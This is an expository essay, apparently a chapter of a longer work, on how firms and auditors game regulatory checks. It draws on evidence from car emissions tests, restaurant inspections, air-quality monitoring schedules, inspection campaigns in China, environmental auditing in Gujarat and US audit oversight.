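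Part of this growth is arithmetic, since the same extra emissions are a larger percentage of a smaller official figure. In 2009 cars emitted 26 grams more on the road than in the laboratory. If that difference had stayed constant, it would have been 22 percent of the official value in 2022. It was actually 44 grams, or 37 percent. Changes in how people drive may account for some of the remaining growth, and the data don't show what manufacturers did to produce the rest.

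In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had installed illegal software in millions of diesel cars. The software detected when a car was undergoing a laboratory test and fully turned on the controls for nitrogen oxides, a group of air pollutants, only during the test. Inspectors could have repeated the laboratory test every week without finding anything. Researchers had first noticed the high emissions by driving the cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board.

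### A new test and a meter in every car

In September 2017 the EU began replacing the old cycle with the Worldwide harmonised Light vehicles Test Procedure, which the European Commission describes as closer to real driving. The ICCT expected the new test to roughly halve the gap. According to CleanTechnica's *ICCT* (2017), Peter Mock of the ICCT also warned that the test had its own loopholes and that the gap could grow again unless the law limited it.

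The gap at first fell by more than the ICCT had expected, from 32.7 to 7.7 percent among cars of the same year, and then rose to 14.1 percent by 2022. The rise looks like manufacturers learning the new test within five years, but both the 7.7 and 14.1 percent figures are uncertain. An earlier ICCT estimate for 2018, from only about 500 cars, was 14 percent, and the 2022 figure comes from about 2,700 cars.

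The gap's low starting point may also have been part of the adaptation. The EU defined its targets for 2025 and 2030 as percentage cuts from a starting level measured with the new test, which gave manufacturers a reason to report high values at first. With a required cut of 15 percent, a manufacturer that starts at 120 grams has to reach 102, while one that reports 130 for the same cars has to reach only 110.5. *Ending the cheating and collusion*, a paper by the campaign group Transport & Environment, claimed that inflating the results by 10 grams would wipe out more than half of the regulation's fuel savings up to 2025. Inflated values would also make the first official figures look realistic. The gap would then widen once manufacturers no longer gained from inflating the values, even if the cars stayed the same.

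ACEA, the European carmakers' association, objected that drivers' records on a website are not fully representative. It told Euractiv, in *Car emissions 14% higher than advertised by manufacturers, study finds*, that the only official source was the fuel meters required in new cars since 2021, which record the total fuel burned and distance covered. Díaz and colleagues have since analysed meter data from about 8 million cars and found a larger gap, of 18 to 19 percent. Their estimate from drivers' records for the same years is only 11 to 12 percent, which is below the earlier 14.1 percent mainly because the ICCT now assumes less CO2 per litre of fuel. ACEA was right that the website, which contains few company cars, was unrepresentative, but the website had made the official figures look better than they were.

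The meter data don't yet show clearly whether the gap for ordinary cars is still growing. The 2023 figure covers only 13 percent of that year's new cars, and without the adjustment to make the sample resemble the whole market, the gap would be almost 23 percent. Autocar's *Report finds WLTP hugely over-estimates car fuel economy* gives the first official results as 23.7 percent for petrol cars and 18.1 percent for diesels. These differences are much larger than the one-point rise in the adjusted series between 2021 and 2023.

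Plug-in hybrids are a clearer case. They can run on a battery or on fuel, and their official emissions value depends on an assumed share of electric driving, which rises with the battery's range. If a car emits 150 grams per kilometre on fuel and nothing on the battery, and the formula assumes 80 percent electric driving, the official value is 30 grams. An owner who drives electrically only 30 percent of the time emits 105 grams, which is 250 percent more than the official value. If the manufacturer then fits a larger battery and the assumed share rises to 85 percent, the official value drops to 22.5 grams. If the owner still drives electrically 30 percent of the time, the car still emits 105 grams, and the gap grows to 367 percent.

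Díaz and colleagues attribute most of the gap to this assumption. They put emissions on the road in 2023 at about five times the official value, but they weight each car's percentage gap equally within its model, so cars with very low official values raise the figure. *Can Plug-in Hybrids Deliver the Promised CO2 Reductions?* (2026), a preprint on 457,303 cars, compares average emissions instead and finds 138 grams on the road against 46 in the test, or three times as much. Either way, the rule rewards a car for being able to run on electricity, whether or not anyone plugs it in.

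The EU adjusted the formula in 2025 and plans another correction for 2027, but a preliminary draft in the European Parliament would suspend later corrections, according to newmobility.news' *ICCT PHEVs emit 5 times more CO2 in real world conditions* (2026). The Commission must also assess by the end of 2026 whether it could use the meters to adjust each manufacturer's results from 2030 if the gap grows.

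The meters are closer to an independent outcome measure than laboratory tests are, because they cover all of a car's driving. They are not fully independent, since manufacturers collected all the data published so far. A manufacturer currently faces no penalty for a meter reading. Once its targets depend on the readings, it will have a reason to influence the meters, and regulators will need to measure fuel use on some cars themselves to check the readings.

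### When there is nowhere to shift

A check on one item changes little if the firm can gain as much by misstating another item at low risk. Suppose the firm from the first section can gain its 100 either by understating revenue or by overstating costs, with a penalty of 1,200 in both cases. If the auditor always checks revenue and always finds an understatement, the firm will report revenue honestly. But if the chance of being caught overstating costs is only 0.05, the expected penalty is 60, less than the gain, so the firm overstates costs instead. Reported profit is then understated by as much as before, even though reported revenue is accurate.

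But moving the false statement may itself be expensive. If the firm has to spend 50 on false invoices, it would lose 60 + 50 = 110 to gain 100 by overstating its costs, so it does better to be honest, even though the auditor is no better at checking costs. So regulators don't have to check every item equally well, provided the remaining ways to cheat are troublesome enough. They can also leave firms unsure which items matter, as some bank supervisors have tried to do by keeping their stress-test models secret.

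Checking reported wages against employers' forms works well in the United States. Carrillo and colleagues note that most Americans report these wages accurately because the tax authority is almost certain to notice and pursue a discrepancy. Employees also have few expenses to claim against their wages, whereas companies can claim additional administrative costs.

Audits of public spending can also reduce the misconduct they target. Gerardino and colleagues cite Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018), who found that audits reduced corruption, and Olken (2007), who found that a higher risk of audit reduced it in road building. So the problem in Chilean purchasing came from this checklist and the freedom to avoid it, not from government audits in general.

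The car limits did reduce real emissions through battery-electric cars, which emit no exhaust CO2 in the test or on the road. Díaz and colleagues estimate that average emissions on the road fell by 15 percent between 2018 and 2023, compared with 28 percent in the official figures. Excluding zero-emission cars, average emissions fell by 1 percent on the road and 16 percent in the official figures. Almost all of the real reduction therefore came from people buying electric cars, which subsidies and cheaper batteries presumably encouraged along with the limits.

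In the first official meter data that Autocar reported, plug-in hybrids still averaged about 23 percent less than cars with only a combustion engine, at 139.5 grams per kilometre. The technology may not explain the whole difference, because buyers of plug-in hybrids may differ from other buyers in how far and how fast they drive.

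## Expected visits and returning inspectors in restaurants, factories and air monitoring

A carmaker that tunes its engines to a published driving cycle knows what the regulator will measure. Firms can also learn who will inspect them and when. A returning inspector may search less carefully, or the firm may have learned to satisfy that inspector's preferences. A firm that knows the date can clean up beforehand. Restaurants provide some of the best evidence on both problems because health departments visit thousands of kitchens, record every violation they find and often change the inspector.

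### A new inspector in Florida

Jin and Lee (2014), in *A Tale of Repetition*, studied 426,831 inspections of 60,976 Florida restaurants between 2003 and 2010. The visits were unannounced, and inspectors checked for 55 kinds of violation. The same inspector usually came three or four times before another took over. Inspectors new to a restaurant recorded 27 percent more violations than returning inspectors, an average of 9.36 compared with 7.38.

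The violation count jumped when a new inspector arrived, dropped sharply on that inspector's second visit, and then changed little until another inspector took over. For critical violations, Florida's most serious category, the estimated drop was 0.29 between the first and second visits and only 0.013 between the second and third.

Repairs could explain much of the similar drop at American factories, but not the whole cycle in Florida, because the number of recorded violations rose again with the next inspector. Unless the restaurant had become dirtier, the previous inspector must have been missing violations or not recording them.

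The gap was wider where the previous inspector had been coming for longer:

| Earlier visits by the previous inspector | Critical violations | Risk factors | Non-critical violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 32% | 25% | 20% |
| 4 to 6 | 49% | 43% | 30% |
| 7 to 9 | 52% | 43% | 33% |
| 10 or more | 48% | 56% | 38% |

The table compares raw averages, which may exaggerate the increase because recorded violations were rising over the period. In Jin and Lee's model with controls, the gap for critical violations grows from 17 percent of the average after one visit to about 26 percent after ten.

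There is little evidence that the agency sent new inspectors to the dirtiest restaurants. A restaurant with more violations at its last inspection was very slightly less likely to get a new inspector. Inspectors changed mostly because staff left or joined, and the gap between new and returning inspectors remained when Jin and Lee used only the changes predicted by local departures and hiring.

Another possible explanation is capture, in which an inspector comes to serve the firm's interests. Jin and Lee think it unlikely because so little money was at stake. Only 1.6 percent of regular inspections led to a fine, and the average fine was $861, so the expected fine was about $14 a visit. A separate branch of the agency set the amount, and the restaurant could appeal. A restaurant willing to pay a bribe would also have had good reason to pay it on the first visit. These arguments make corruption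 implausible, but an inspector who has got to know the cook may still overlook a dirty shelf out of friendliness.

### Catering to the inspector, or a less careful search

Jin and Lee propose two explanations for the gap. Restaurants may cater to the inspector they expect. If the last one focused on bathrooms and ignored food temperatures, the owner cleans the bathroom and neglects the fridge, and a new inspector who checks temperatures finds many violations. Alternatively, inspectors may pay less attention once they know a restaurant, checking only the parts where they found problems before.

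To separate the two, Jin and Lee estimated how strict each inspector was in each category of violation, using that inspector's records from every restaurant. In simplified form, their model is

log(expected violations) = a × new + s(current) + b × [s(current) − s(previous)] + other factors,

where *new* is 1 on an inspector's first visit to a restaurant and 0 afterwards, and s is the inspector's strictness. Imagine an inspector who takes over two similar restaurants, one from a lenient colleague and one from a strict colleague. If restaurants cater to the inspector they expect, the newcomer should find more violations where the lenient colleague used to go, and b should be positive. Closer attention on a first visit should raise the count by the same percentage in both restaurants, and a measures that.

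The estimates suggest that attention is the main explanation. An inspector 65 percent stricter than the previous one found only 1.9 percent more critical violations because of that difference in strictness. The difference had no detectable effect on risk factors, and its effect on non-critical violations was in the opposite direction from the one expected. The first-visit effect was much larger, at 17.5 percent for critical violations, 14.6 percent for risk factors and 12.7 percent for non-critical violations. Jin and Lee therefore attribute between about half and two-thirds of the raw gap to attention. The published article, *A Tale of Repetition* (Jin and Lee, 2018), gives the same range for the first-visit effect, 13 to 18 percent.

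Two other results fit this explanation. Inspectors who had done 30 or fewer inspections found 18 to 27 percent more violations than others, and inspectors found fewer violations as the day went on.

But the first-visit effect, a, includes anything that first visits have in common, such as a new inspector's lack of sympathy for the cook. The strictness scores are also coarse because they cover whole categories, while a restaurant can cater to an inspector's interest in a single item. When Jin and Lee repeated the analysis for four common items, the first-visit effect was 16.7 and 10.8 percent for two risk factors, but only 9.0 and 3.8 percent for two non-critical items. Catering may therefore matter more than the main estimates suggest, at least for minor violations. The Florida data also included no independent measure of how clean the kitchens were.

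Restaurants in Los Angeles County receive a public letter grade. In inspection records from 2000 to 2010, grades rose with repeated visits by the same inspector and dropped when a new one arrived. After a change of procedure in 2007, inspectors who knew a restaurant well were more likely to mark rules as "Not Observed", which avoids recording a violation. Customers' complaints, which do not depend on the inspector, became about 10 percent more likely each time the number of repeat visits nearly tripled. If familiar inspectors had recorded fewer violations because the kitchens were cleaner, complaints should have fallen.

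Private auditors show a similar pattern. Companies that buy from factories abroad often have auditors check the suppliers' labour standards against a code of conduct. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) found that auditors reported more violations at factories they had not audited before. Teams carried out these audits, so familiarity seems to matter even when no auditor works alone. Private auditors may also depend on the audited firm for their fee, which would give them a motive for leniency that Florida's inspectors didn't have.

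### Video inspections by appointment

Rotating inspectors does little good if the firm knows when they are coming. *Anticipated Monitoring, Inhibited Detection, and Diminished Deterrence* (Makofske, 2024) studies inspections that became predictable in Maricopa County, Arizona, because of the COVID-19 pandemic. In May 2020 the county began using video calls to inspect kitchens that served vulnerable people, such as those in hospitals and nursing homes. Inspectors had to arrange the calls with the person in charge. Other establishments still received unannounced visits, so the paper compares 619 establishments that switched to video with 13,660 that did not.

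Kitchens have notice of a video inspection, and the inspector sees less than during a visit. To isolate the effect of notice, Makofske looked at five violations for which staff had to demonstrate compliance on camera with a thermometer or test strips, for instance by showing that cold food was cold enough. An inspector watching these tests on video should miss little. Inspectors still found about 53 percent fewer of these violations by video, and the count returned to its old level at the next unannounced visit.

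Almost all of the fall appeared at the first video inspection, which is good evidence that staff fixed problems just before the call. If they had learned better hygiene by taking the measurements themselves, as the county hoped, the improvement should have come after the first call and lasted into later visits. The county lets establishments choose, before each inspection starts, whether to receive a public grade, and they chose one more often when the inspection was by video.

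Staff had more time to prepare for a video call than for a surprise visit, but they may need much less. Inspectors in Las Vegas often check several food businesses in the same building during one visit. Makofske's 2021 study of these buildings found more violations at a business when inspectors started with it than when they reached it later. The difference came from violations that staff can fix quickly, which suggests that news of the inspection had spread through the building rather than that inspectors had tired, although inspectors in Florida did find fewer violations as the day went on. Makofske (2019), in *Inspection Regimes and Regulatory Compliance*, found a similar difference in Los Angeles between days when a business was the only one inspected in its building and days when it was one of many.

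Advance notice can also weaken deterrence between inspections. Makofske found that announced video inspections recorded 39 percent fewer total violations than before (41 percent in the 2025 revision). The first unannounced visit afterwards recorded 25 percent more than the pre-pandemic average (28 percent in the revision). Makofske interprets this increase as kitchens relaxing because they expected a warning before the next inspection. Violations were close to normal again at the second unannounced visit, so the first one may have been enough to restore deterrence.

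The rise after video inspections could have another cause. A cracked floor or broken seal that the camera misses goes unrepaired until an inspector next visits in person. Suppose a kitchen takes the same care throughout and develops one such fault between inspections, which an in-person visit always finds. After two video inspections that miss everything, the next in-person visit finds three faults, and the visit after that finds one.

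The five kinds of violation that staff could demonstrate on camera did not rise above their old level when visits resumed, so the extra violations must have been of other kinds. That is what we would expect if missed faults had built up. Makofske's evidence that kitchens prepared for the call is stronger than his evidence that they became careless between calls.

Makofske also finds that the increase was concentrated among higher-risk establishments with poor records. Those with the worst inspections in 2018 had 31 to 46 percent more severity-weighted violations when visits resumed, while those with perfect records hardly changed. He suggests moving some visits from low-risk kitchens with clean records to high-risk ones with bad records, where losing a proper visit did the most damage, whether through carelessness or accumulated faults.

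### An air monitor with a published calendar

Some regulators publish the dates of their checks in advance. Under the US Clean Air Act, counties must keep particulate pollution below national limits. Many monitoring stations collect particles on a filter that staff have to fetch and analyse, so the EPA lets these stations run only every sixth day. It posts the calendar on its website before the year begins.

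*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite measurements to track pollution on the other five days. The satellite crosses the United States every morning at about 10:30 and records how much sunlight the particles in the air scatter and absorb. It measures a whole column of air over a square 10 kilometres wide, once a day, so it is only a rough guide to what people breathe at street level. But it passes on both monitored and unmonitored days, and nobody on the ground can adjust it.

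Between 2001 and 2013, the air near 1,193 stations that sampled every sixth day contained 1.6 percent more particles on unmonitored days. Weather and traffic do not normally follow a six-day cycle, and Zou found no such gap near stations that ran every day. At 490 sites where a six-day station closed, the gap disappeared after the closure.

The average gap is small because most counties had no reason to act. The gap was more than 7 percent when a county's pollution in the previous month had exceeded the annual limit of 15 micrograms per cubic metre, but was not detectable when pollution had been far below the limit.

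A gap of that size could hide a violation. Suppose a monitor that samples one day in six records an average of 14.9 micrograms, and the air is 7 percent dirtier on the other days, at 15.9. The true average is (14.9 + 5 × 15.9) / 6, or about 15.7, which is above the limit even though the official record shows that the county complies.

After a station closed, pollution rose on the days when it would have run and stayed about the same on the rest. Polluters had apparently cut emissions on monitored days without moving them to other days, so monitoring did reduce pollution somewhat one day in six. The station's readings were accurate for those days but did not represent the other five.

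Dozens of separate factories seem unlikely to coordinate such a cut. Local governments could, and they bear part of the cost when a county breaks the limit. When they expect bad air, they also issue public warnings asking people to drive less and save energy. Zou found that warnings were about 10 percent more likely to begin on a monitored day. The increase amounts to only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings he examined, so it cannot explain much of the gap, but it shows that some local authorities were taking the monitoring schedule into account.

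Industry also had to be able to adjust its output. Large gaps were more common in counties with many wood-product factories, which run at about 60 percent of capacity and can presumably shift production between days. Power stations, which often run around the clock, cannot do this as cheaply.

Stations that ran every third day had a gap of less than 0.3 percent, which could be due to chance. More frequent monitoring therefore seems to have reduced the gaming, whereas more frequent inspections of Chilean fish markets brought no clear benefit. Fish sellers could hide their hake from inspectors, but a county can only lower its readings by cleaning the air, which costs more to do on one day in three than on one day in six.

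Running air monitors every day would leave no predictable days without monitoring, but local agencies would still operate the monitors. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) tested whether monitors tended to shut down when local government forecasts predicted bad air. Among more than 1,300 monitors, they found clusters with this pattern in 14 metropolitan areas. A monitor can fail in bad air for innocent reasons, but a regulator that relies on continuous monitoring needs to examine the missing hours as well as the readings.

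### A month of inspections in China

China's central government sent inspection teams from province to province in 2016 and 2017 to crack down on air pollution. The teams arrived publicly and stayed for a month, so factory managers knew when inspectors were present. Karplus and Wu (2020), in *Crackdowns in Hierarchies*, estimated that sulphur dioxide concentrations at coal power plants in the targeted cities fell by 25 to 27 percent during the inspections and rose again once they ended. Later estimates put the fall at 25 to 52 percent relative to cities the teams had not yet reached, and the reversal at 54 to 62 percent.

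Plants cut pollution partly by generating less electricity, which they could not keep up for long. Pollution returned soonest at state-owned plants that answered to the central government. This may be because local officials, who remained after the inspection teams left, had less power over those plants than over locally controlled ones.

These figures may overstate how much the air improved. Karplus, Zhang and Almond (2018), in *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China*, compared readings from continuous monitors in power plant smokestacks with satellite data when stricter limits took effect in 2014. The monitors showed a 13.9 percent fall in sulphur dioxide, and the satellites showed about half that. Satellites also detect sulphur dioxide from other sources, which would make a real fall at the plants look smaller, so the difference doesn't prove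 that plants falsified their readings. But if the inspection estimates come from similar monitors, some of the temporary clean-up may have occurred only in the readings.

Studies of whole cities disagree about whether the inspections worked. Feng, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Campaign-style governance of air pollution in China*, found that the first round reduced pollution and that the gains outlasted the inspections, mainly for sulphur dioxide and coarse particles. *Does the “Miracle Drug” of Environmental Governance Really Improve Air Quality* reports lower particle and carbon monoxide pollution but no significant effect on sulphur dioxide. City air includes emissions from homes, vehicles and small factories as well as power plants, so a city's air could stay cleaner even if its power plants relapsed. Even so, the evidence for a temporary clean-up is weaker in China than in Arizona,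 where the same kitchens returned to the same five violations.

### Fresh eyes or knowledge of the site

The Florida results seem to support rotating inspectors. In Jin and Lee's simulation, assigning inspectors at random within each district would raise the share of visits by someone new to the restaurant from 27 to more than 80 percent, and recorded violations would rise by 11 to 18 percent. The simulation holds restaurants' incentives fixed, but an owner who expected a new inspector every time would have less reason to study one inspector's habits and more reason to obey all the rules.

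Rotating inspectors also means more travel. Most of a Florida inspector's work was in four postal districts or fewer, partly because the agency assigned inspectors close to home. If longer journeys reduced the number of visits by more than about 10 to 15 percent, the agency would find fewer violations in total than it would without rotation.

Jin and Lee consider training as an alternative. Making every inspector as strict as the strictest would add 12 to 17 times as many recorded violations as random assignment would. But the estimates of strictness are imprecise. For risk factors, only eight of the 358 inspectors differed from the most active one by more than chance would explain. The inspector who appears strictest may partly owe that ranking to an unusual run of restaurants, which training could not reproduce.

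Rotating inspectors also suits restaurants, because a newcomer can understand a kitchen within an hour. Suppose a site has 20 violations. A returning inspector examines 60 percent of the site and recognises 90 percent of the violations there, and so finds 10.8. A newcomer examines 90 percent of the site. In a kitchen, the newcomer might recognise 70 percent of the violations in that area and find 12.6. In a chemical works, the newcomer might recognise only half and find nine, so the returning inspector would find more despite the narrower search.

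An agency can retain what an inspector learns about a site after that inspector moves on. The British tax authority kept what it learned from an audit in its files, where a different official could use it the following year. In Florida, the previous inspector's report was mostly ticks against 55 printed items and did not describe the layout of the kitchen. With better notes, an agency would lose less knowledge when it rotated its staff. It could also keep an experienced inspector on a complicated site and add a newcomer, or occasionally send someone else to repeat part of the inspection without seeing the first result. None of these studies tested such arrangements.

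### When notice does little harm

Surprise visits also have drawbacks. During the first weeks of the pandemic, Maricopa's inspectors kept making unannounced visits and often found the premises closed. A phone call would have saved the trip but also warned the owner. In larger organisations, an inspector may need a guide, safety equipment, passwords, or an engineer who can run the machine under test, so one who arrives without notice may see only what happens to be open that day.

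Random dates can also be impractical, or fail to stay secret. Zou points out that a random schedule would be difficult for filter-based air monitors because they need fieldwork and laboratory analysis. The EPA could draw random dates in advance, but local agencies would have to know them, and Zou's evidence suggests that some of those agencies help polluters prepare.

Advance notice does more harm when the firm can quickly change what the auditor will see. Kitchen staff can cool food or mix fresh sanitiser in an hour or two, so even a day's notice is too much. A power plant can burn less coal for a month, which makes a visible month-long campaign a poor test of how it runs the rest of the year. Replacing a ventilation system takes longer, but a firm that does so because it knows an inspector is coming has complied.

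An auditor who has to give notice can still keep part of the check secret, for instance by announcing the day but choosing on arrival which rooms to enter or which samples to take. Records made before the announcement also help if the firm cannot rewrite them. Maricopa's inspectors would have learned more about the previous month from a fridge's automatic temperature log than from a thermometer held up to a camera.

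## Inspecting private auditors in Gujarat and the United States

Unlike Florida's restaurant inspectors, third-party auditors often depend on the firm they audit for their fee and their next contract. They may lose a client by reporting a violation and attract others by being known as lenient. Some regulators therefore check the auditors too. Because these checks are repeated, auditors can learn from them, as firms learn from audits.

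### Audits that cost less than the measurements

The Indian state of Gujarat has required yearly environmental audits of highly polluting plants since 1996, when its High Court concluded that government inspections were failing to enforce pollution limits. Each plant hired a certified audit firm, which had to visit in three seasons, measure pollutants in the wastewater and boiler smoke, and report to the state's pollution regulator.

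An audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify firms that filed false reports. But the plant chose and paid the next auditor, so rotation did little to make auditors independent.

In *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit. Taking and analysing all the samples would have cost roughly 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the most common kind in their study, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. The regulator considered the reports unreliable and barely reviewed them.

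To check the auditors' reports, the researchers had staff from independent engineering colleges visit plants without warning and measure the same pollutants at the same places. For dust from boilers, auditors reported 73 percent of plants in a narrow band just below the legal limit and 7 percent above it. In these back-checks, 19 percent of plants were in that band and 59 percent were above the limit.

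Auditors most likely made up many of the numbers. If plants had been aiming for the limit to save money, or if the regulator had set it at a level that most plants already met, the back-checks should have clustered below it too. Plants also knew when the auditor was coming and could have run their filters harder that day, much as kitchens in Arizona prepared for video inspections. That could explain some low readings, but it is unlikely to explain why nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit.

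Across all pollutants, about 56 percent of back-check readings were within the limits, compared with about 85 percent of the auditors' readings. So roughly 29 percent of the readings falsely showed compliance.

### The reform and its results

The experiment covered 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities, Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a new system in 2009 and 2010, which had four parts:

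- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit.
- The engineering colleges back-checked a random 20 percent of readings, typically about ten days after the audit. Auditors knew the percentage but not which readings would be checked.
- In the second year only, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

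By the last round of audits in the second year, the reform had cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. Some remained, as auditors reported 39 percent of dust readings in the band just below the limit, while the back-checks found 14 percent there.

Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at plants in the new system. The improvement therefore did not come only from more honest firms joining the programme.

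About six months after the last audits, the researchers took their own measurements of pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, which fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero.

The share of readings within the limits rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Many plants were so far above the limits that they could pollute less and still not comply. At plants that discharged without further treatment, organic pollution in the wastewater averaged 191 milligrams per litre, against a limit of 30. A reduction of 0.30 standard deviations would lower that average to about 130.

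The dirtiest plants cut their emissions most. They also risked the most from an honest report, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for plants far above the limits. The size of the effect depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1 percent of readings, the estimated reduction shrank from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. They believe the extreme readings are real because those plants had polluted heavily before.

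The regulator received more reports of violations under the new system even as pollution fell. An official who judged the reform by reported violations would have wrongly concluded that it made plants dirtier.

### Why the parts are hard to separate

The sample was too small to test each part of the reform separately, and the researchers expected the parts to depend on one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, despite the back-checks. If the fee did not cover the laboratory tests, even a randomly assigned auditor would have a reason to invent the results. Without back-checks, the plant could secretly pay the assigned auditor for a favourable report.

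Higher pay alone probably would not have stopped auditors from inventing readings. Duflo and colleagues estimate that taking and analysing the samples cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than not measuring, while the new fee was only 21,000 rupees above the old average. An auditor paid the new fee would usually still have earned more by making up the readings.

Pay for accuracy is the only part of the new system whose effect can be estimated separately, because it began a year after the other three. When it started, reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at plants in the new system, with no similar jump at the other plants. But no group kept the other three parts without pay for accuracy, so the estimate depends on assumptions about how reporting would otherwise have changed.

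Tentative evidence also suggests that back-checks alone made auditors report more accurately. In the last round, the researchers began back-checking plants under the old system, where auditors did not expect it. Audit firms that had recently been back-checked then reported more accurately at other plants in that system. They may have realised that someone could now check their work there too.

### What two years can show

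The researchers measured the fall in false reports in the sixth round of audits, when auditors had faced back-checks for nearly two years, so it was not just a reaction to the first back-check.

The first-year reports are less reassuring. Reported pollution at plants in the new system fell from season to season, jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, and then fell again. Duflo and colleagues attribute the falls to plants cleaning up. But the jump suggests that auditors were still understating pollution in the first year, when back-checks had no stated consequences. Some of the first-year decline could therefore have occurred because auditors noticed that nothing happened to those who failed a back-check.

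Given more time, auditors might also have learned to exploit the accuracy score. The score was the average difference between audit and back-check readings across pollutants, with overstatements counted as positive and understatements as negative. An auditor could hide a violation by understating one pollutant by a standard deviation, overstate a harmless one by the same amount, and still score well. There is no evidence that anyone did this, but companies in Ecuador made a similar adjustment when they offset higher revenue with higher costs. Scoring each pollutant separately would remove this loophole.

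A permanent system could also work better than a trial. Auditors who expected decades of work would have more future income to lose, and so more reason to stay honest, than auditors who knew that the programme would end after two years.

The regulator adopted only two of the trial's four parts in January 2015, random assignment and double-checking of auditors' work, according to 3ie, a non-profit organisation that supported the evaluation. Repeating the back-checks several years into the permanent system would test durability much better than the original trial did.

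### Twice as many government inspections

The same four economists ran another experiment in Gujarat at the same time, on the regulator's own inspections. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) reports that compliance rose only slightly when they doubled the inspection rate at a randomly chosen group of plants and assigned the extra visits at random.

The researchers attribute this result to the extra visits going to the wrong plants. When the regulator's staff chose where to go, they concentrated on plants they expected to be the dirtiest. The researchers estimate that half of all plants received less than one inspection a year, while the worst might receive ten. The random visits found fewer of the extreme polluters that the regulator was most likely to punish severely. In the deterrence condition, the extra visits raised the audit probability at many plants where the expected penalty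 was low.

The researchers used a model to estimate that inspections chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections. That estimate depends on the model's assumptions, whereas the small rise in compliance comes directly from the experiment.

This result is compatible with the evidence from Chile that supports unpredictable inspections. That evidence concerned when inspectors visited, not whom they visited, and a regulator can concentrate on the worst plants while keeping the dates secret.

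### How the United States inspects company auditors

American companies choose and pay the accountants who audit their financial statements, as Gujarat's plants did under the old system. In 2002, after a series of accounting scandals, Congress left that arrangement in place but created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the auditors. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, oversees the Board.

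The Board must inspect an audit firm every year if the firm audits more than 100 companies that issue securities to the public, and at least once every three years otherwise. It currently inspects six firms every year: BDO, Grant Thornton and the "Big Four" of Deloitte, Ernst & Young (EY), KPMG and PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC).

The Board selects which of a firm's audits to examine partly by risk and partly at random. Its inspectors, who are experienced former auditors, spend about a week on each audit, according to Aobdia, who studies audit regulation. They read the working papers, in which the auditors record their tests and evidence, and question the people who did the work, but they do not audit the company again.

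The most serious finding is that the auditor did not have enough evidence to support its opinion. The company's accounts may still be correct, just as a plant may be within the limit even if the auditor never took a sample. The Board publishes these findings. It keeps criticisms of the firm's quality controls secret for 12 months, and permanently if the firm fixes the problems in that time.

### Do the inspections improve audits?

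Hanlon and Shroff (2022), in *Insights into auditor public oversight boards*, conclude that most of the evidence shows inspections improve audit quality. Much of this evidence compares auditors or clients before and after the Board began or expanded its oversight. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, compared companies that came under oversight at different times and found that investors reacted more strongly to earnings announcements once oversight began. This suggests that investors trusted the figures more.

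Another study found that misstatements in company accounts fell in places where the Board opened new offices, compared with other places (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *The Efficacy of PCAOB Operational Decision Making*, 2021). Misstatements are a better measure than the Board's own findings because they concern the accounts themselves. But they are only partly independent of auditors, since someone has to discover an error before researchers can count it.

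The Board's enforcement may also deter auditors it does not directly target. *PCAOB Monitoring and Auditor Effort*, a paper by Liu and Matsuno (2026), cites research by Lamoreaux and colleagues, who found that after the Board punished one office of a large audit firm, the firm's other offices improved their work. When the punished office belonged to a small firm, its local competitors improved instead.

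Most of this research measures the effect of starting or strengthening oversight, so it doesn't show what a large firm's twentieth yearly inspection adds. Finding rates have not fallen steadily. *Botched Audits*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), reports that each of the Big Four had a higher rate in its latest inspection at the time than in the earliest one for which POGO could calculate it. PwC's rate then dropped from 30 percent in 2019 to 1.9 percent in 2020 and was 3.6 percent in 2021, according to Compliance Week's *PCAOB 2021 inspection reports*. EY's rose from 21 percent in 2021 to 37 percent in 2023.

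These swings could reflect changes in the audits, in how closely inspectors looked, or in which audits they picked. The Board warns that the audits it inspects are not a representative sample.

Firms have also adapted in ways that have little to do with audit quality. *A Multi-Method Analysis of the PCAOB's Relationship With the Audit Profession* covers the early inspections of the largest firms and includes interviews with eight inspectors and six audit partners. The PCAOB treated a firm's public disagreement with its findings as a sign of non-compliance and considered it in later inspections. The firms stopped disagreeing in public, but some resentment may have remained, so their silence doesn't show that they accepted the findings.

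### What a clean record is worth

An auditor who expects closer scrutiny after a bad inspection has an extra reason to do careful work now. Liu and Matsuno propose a way to measure this incentive. In their model, the chance that the Board reports a deficiency is

chance of a reported deficiency = monitoring intensity × chance that the audit is deficient.

This relationship, in which monitoring intensity is the detection probability, makes falling findings hard to interpret. In a two-period illustration, the intensity is 0.23 for an auditor whose last inspection was clean and 0.90 for one whose last inspection found a deficiency. An audit is deficient with probability 0.6 if the auditor makes little effort and 0.2 if the auditor works hard. Working hard lowers the auditor's payoff by 0.5, and a reported deficiency lowers it by 2.

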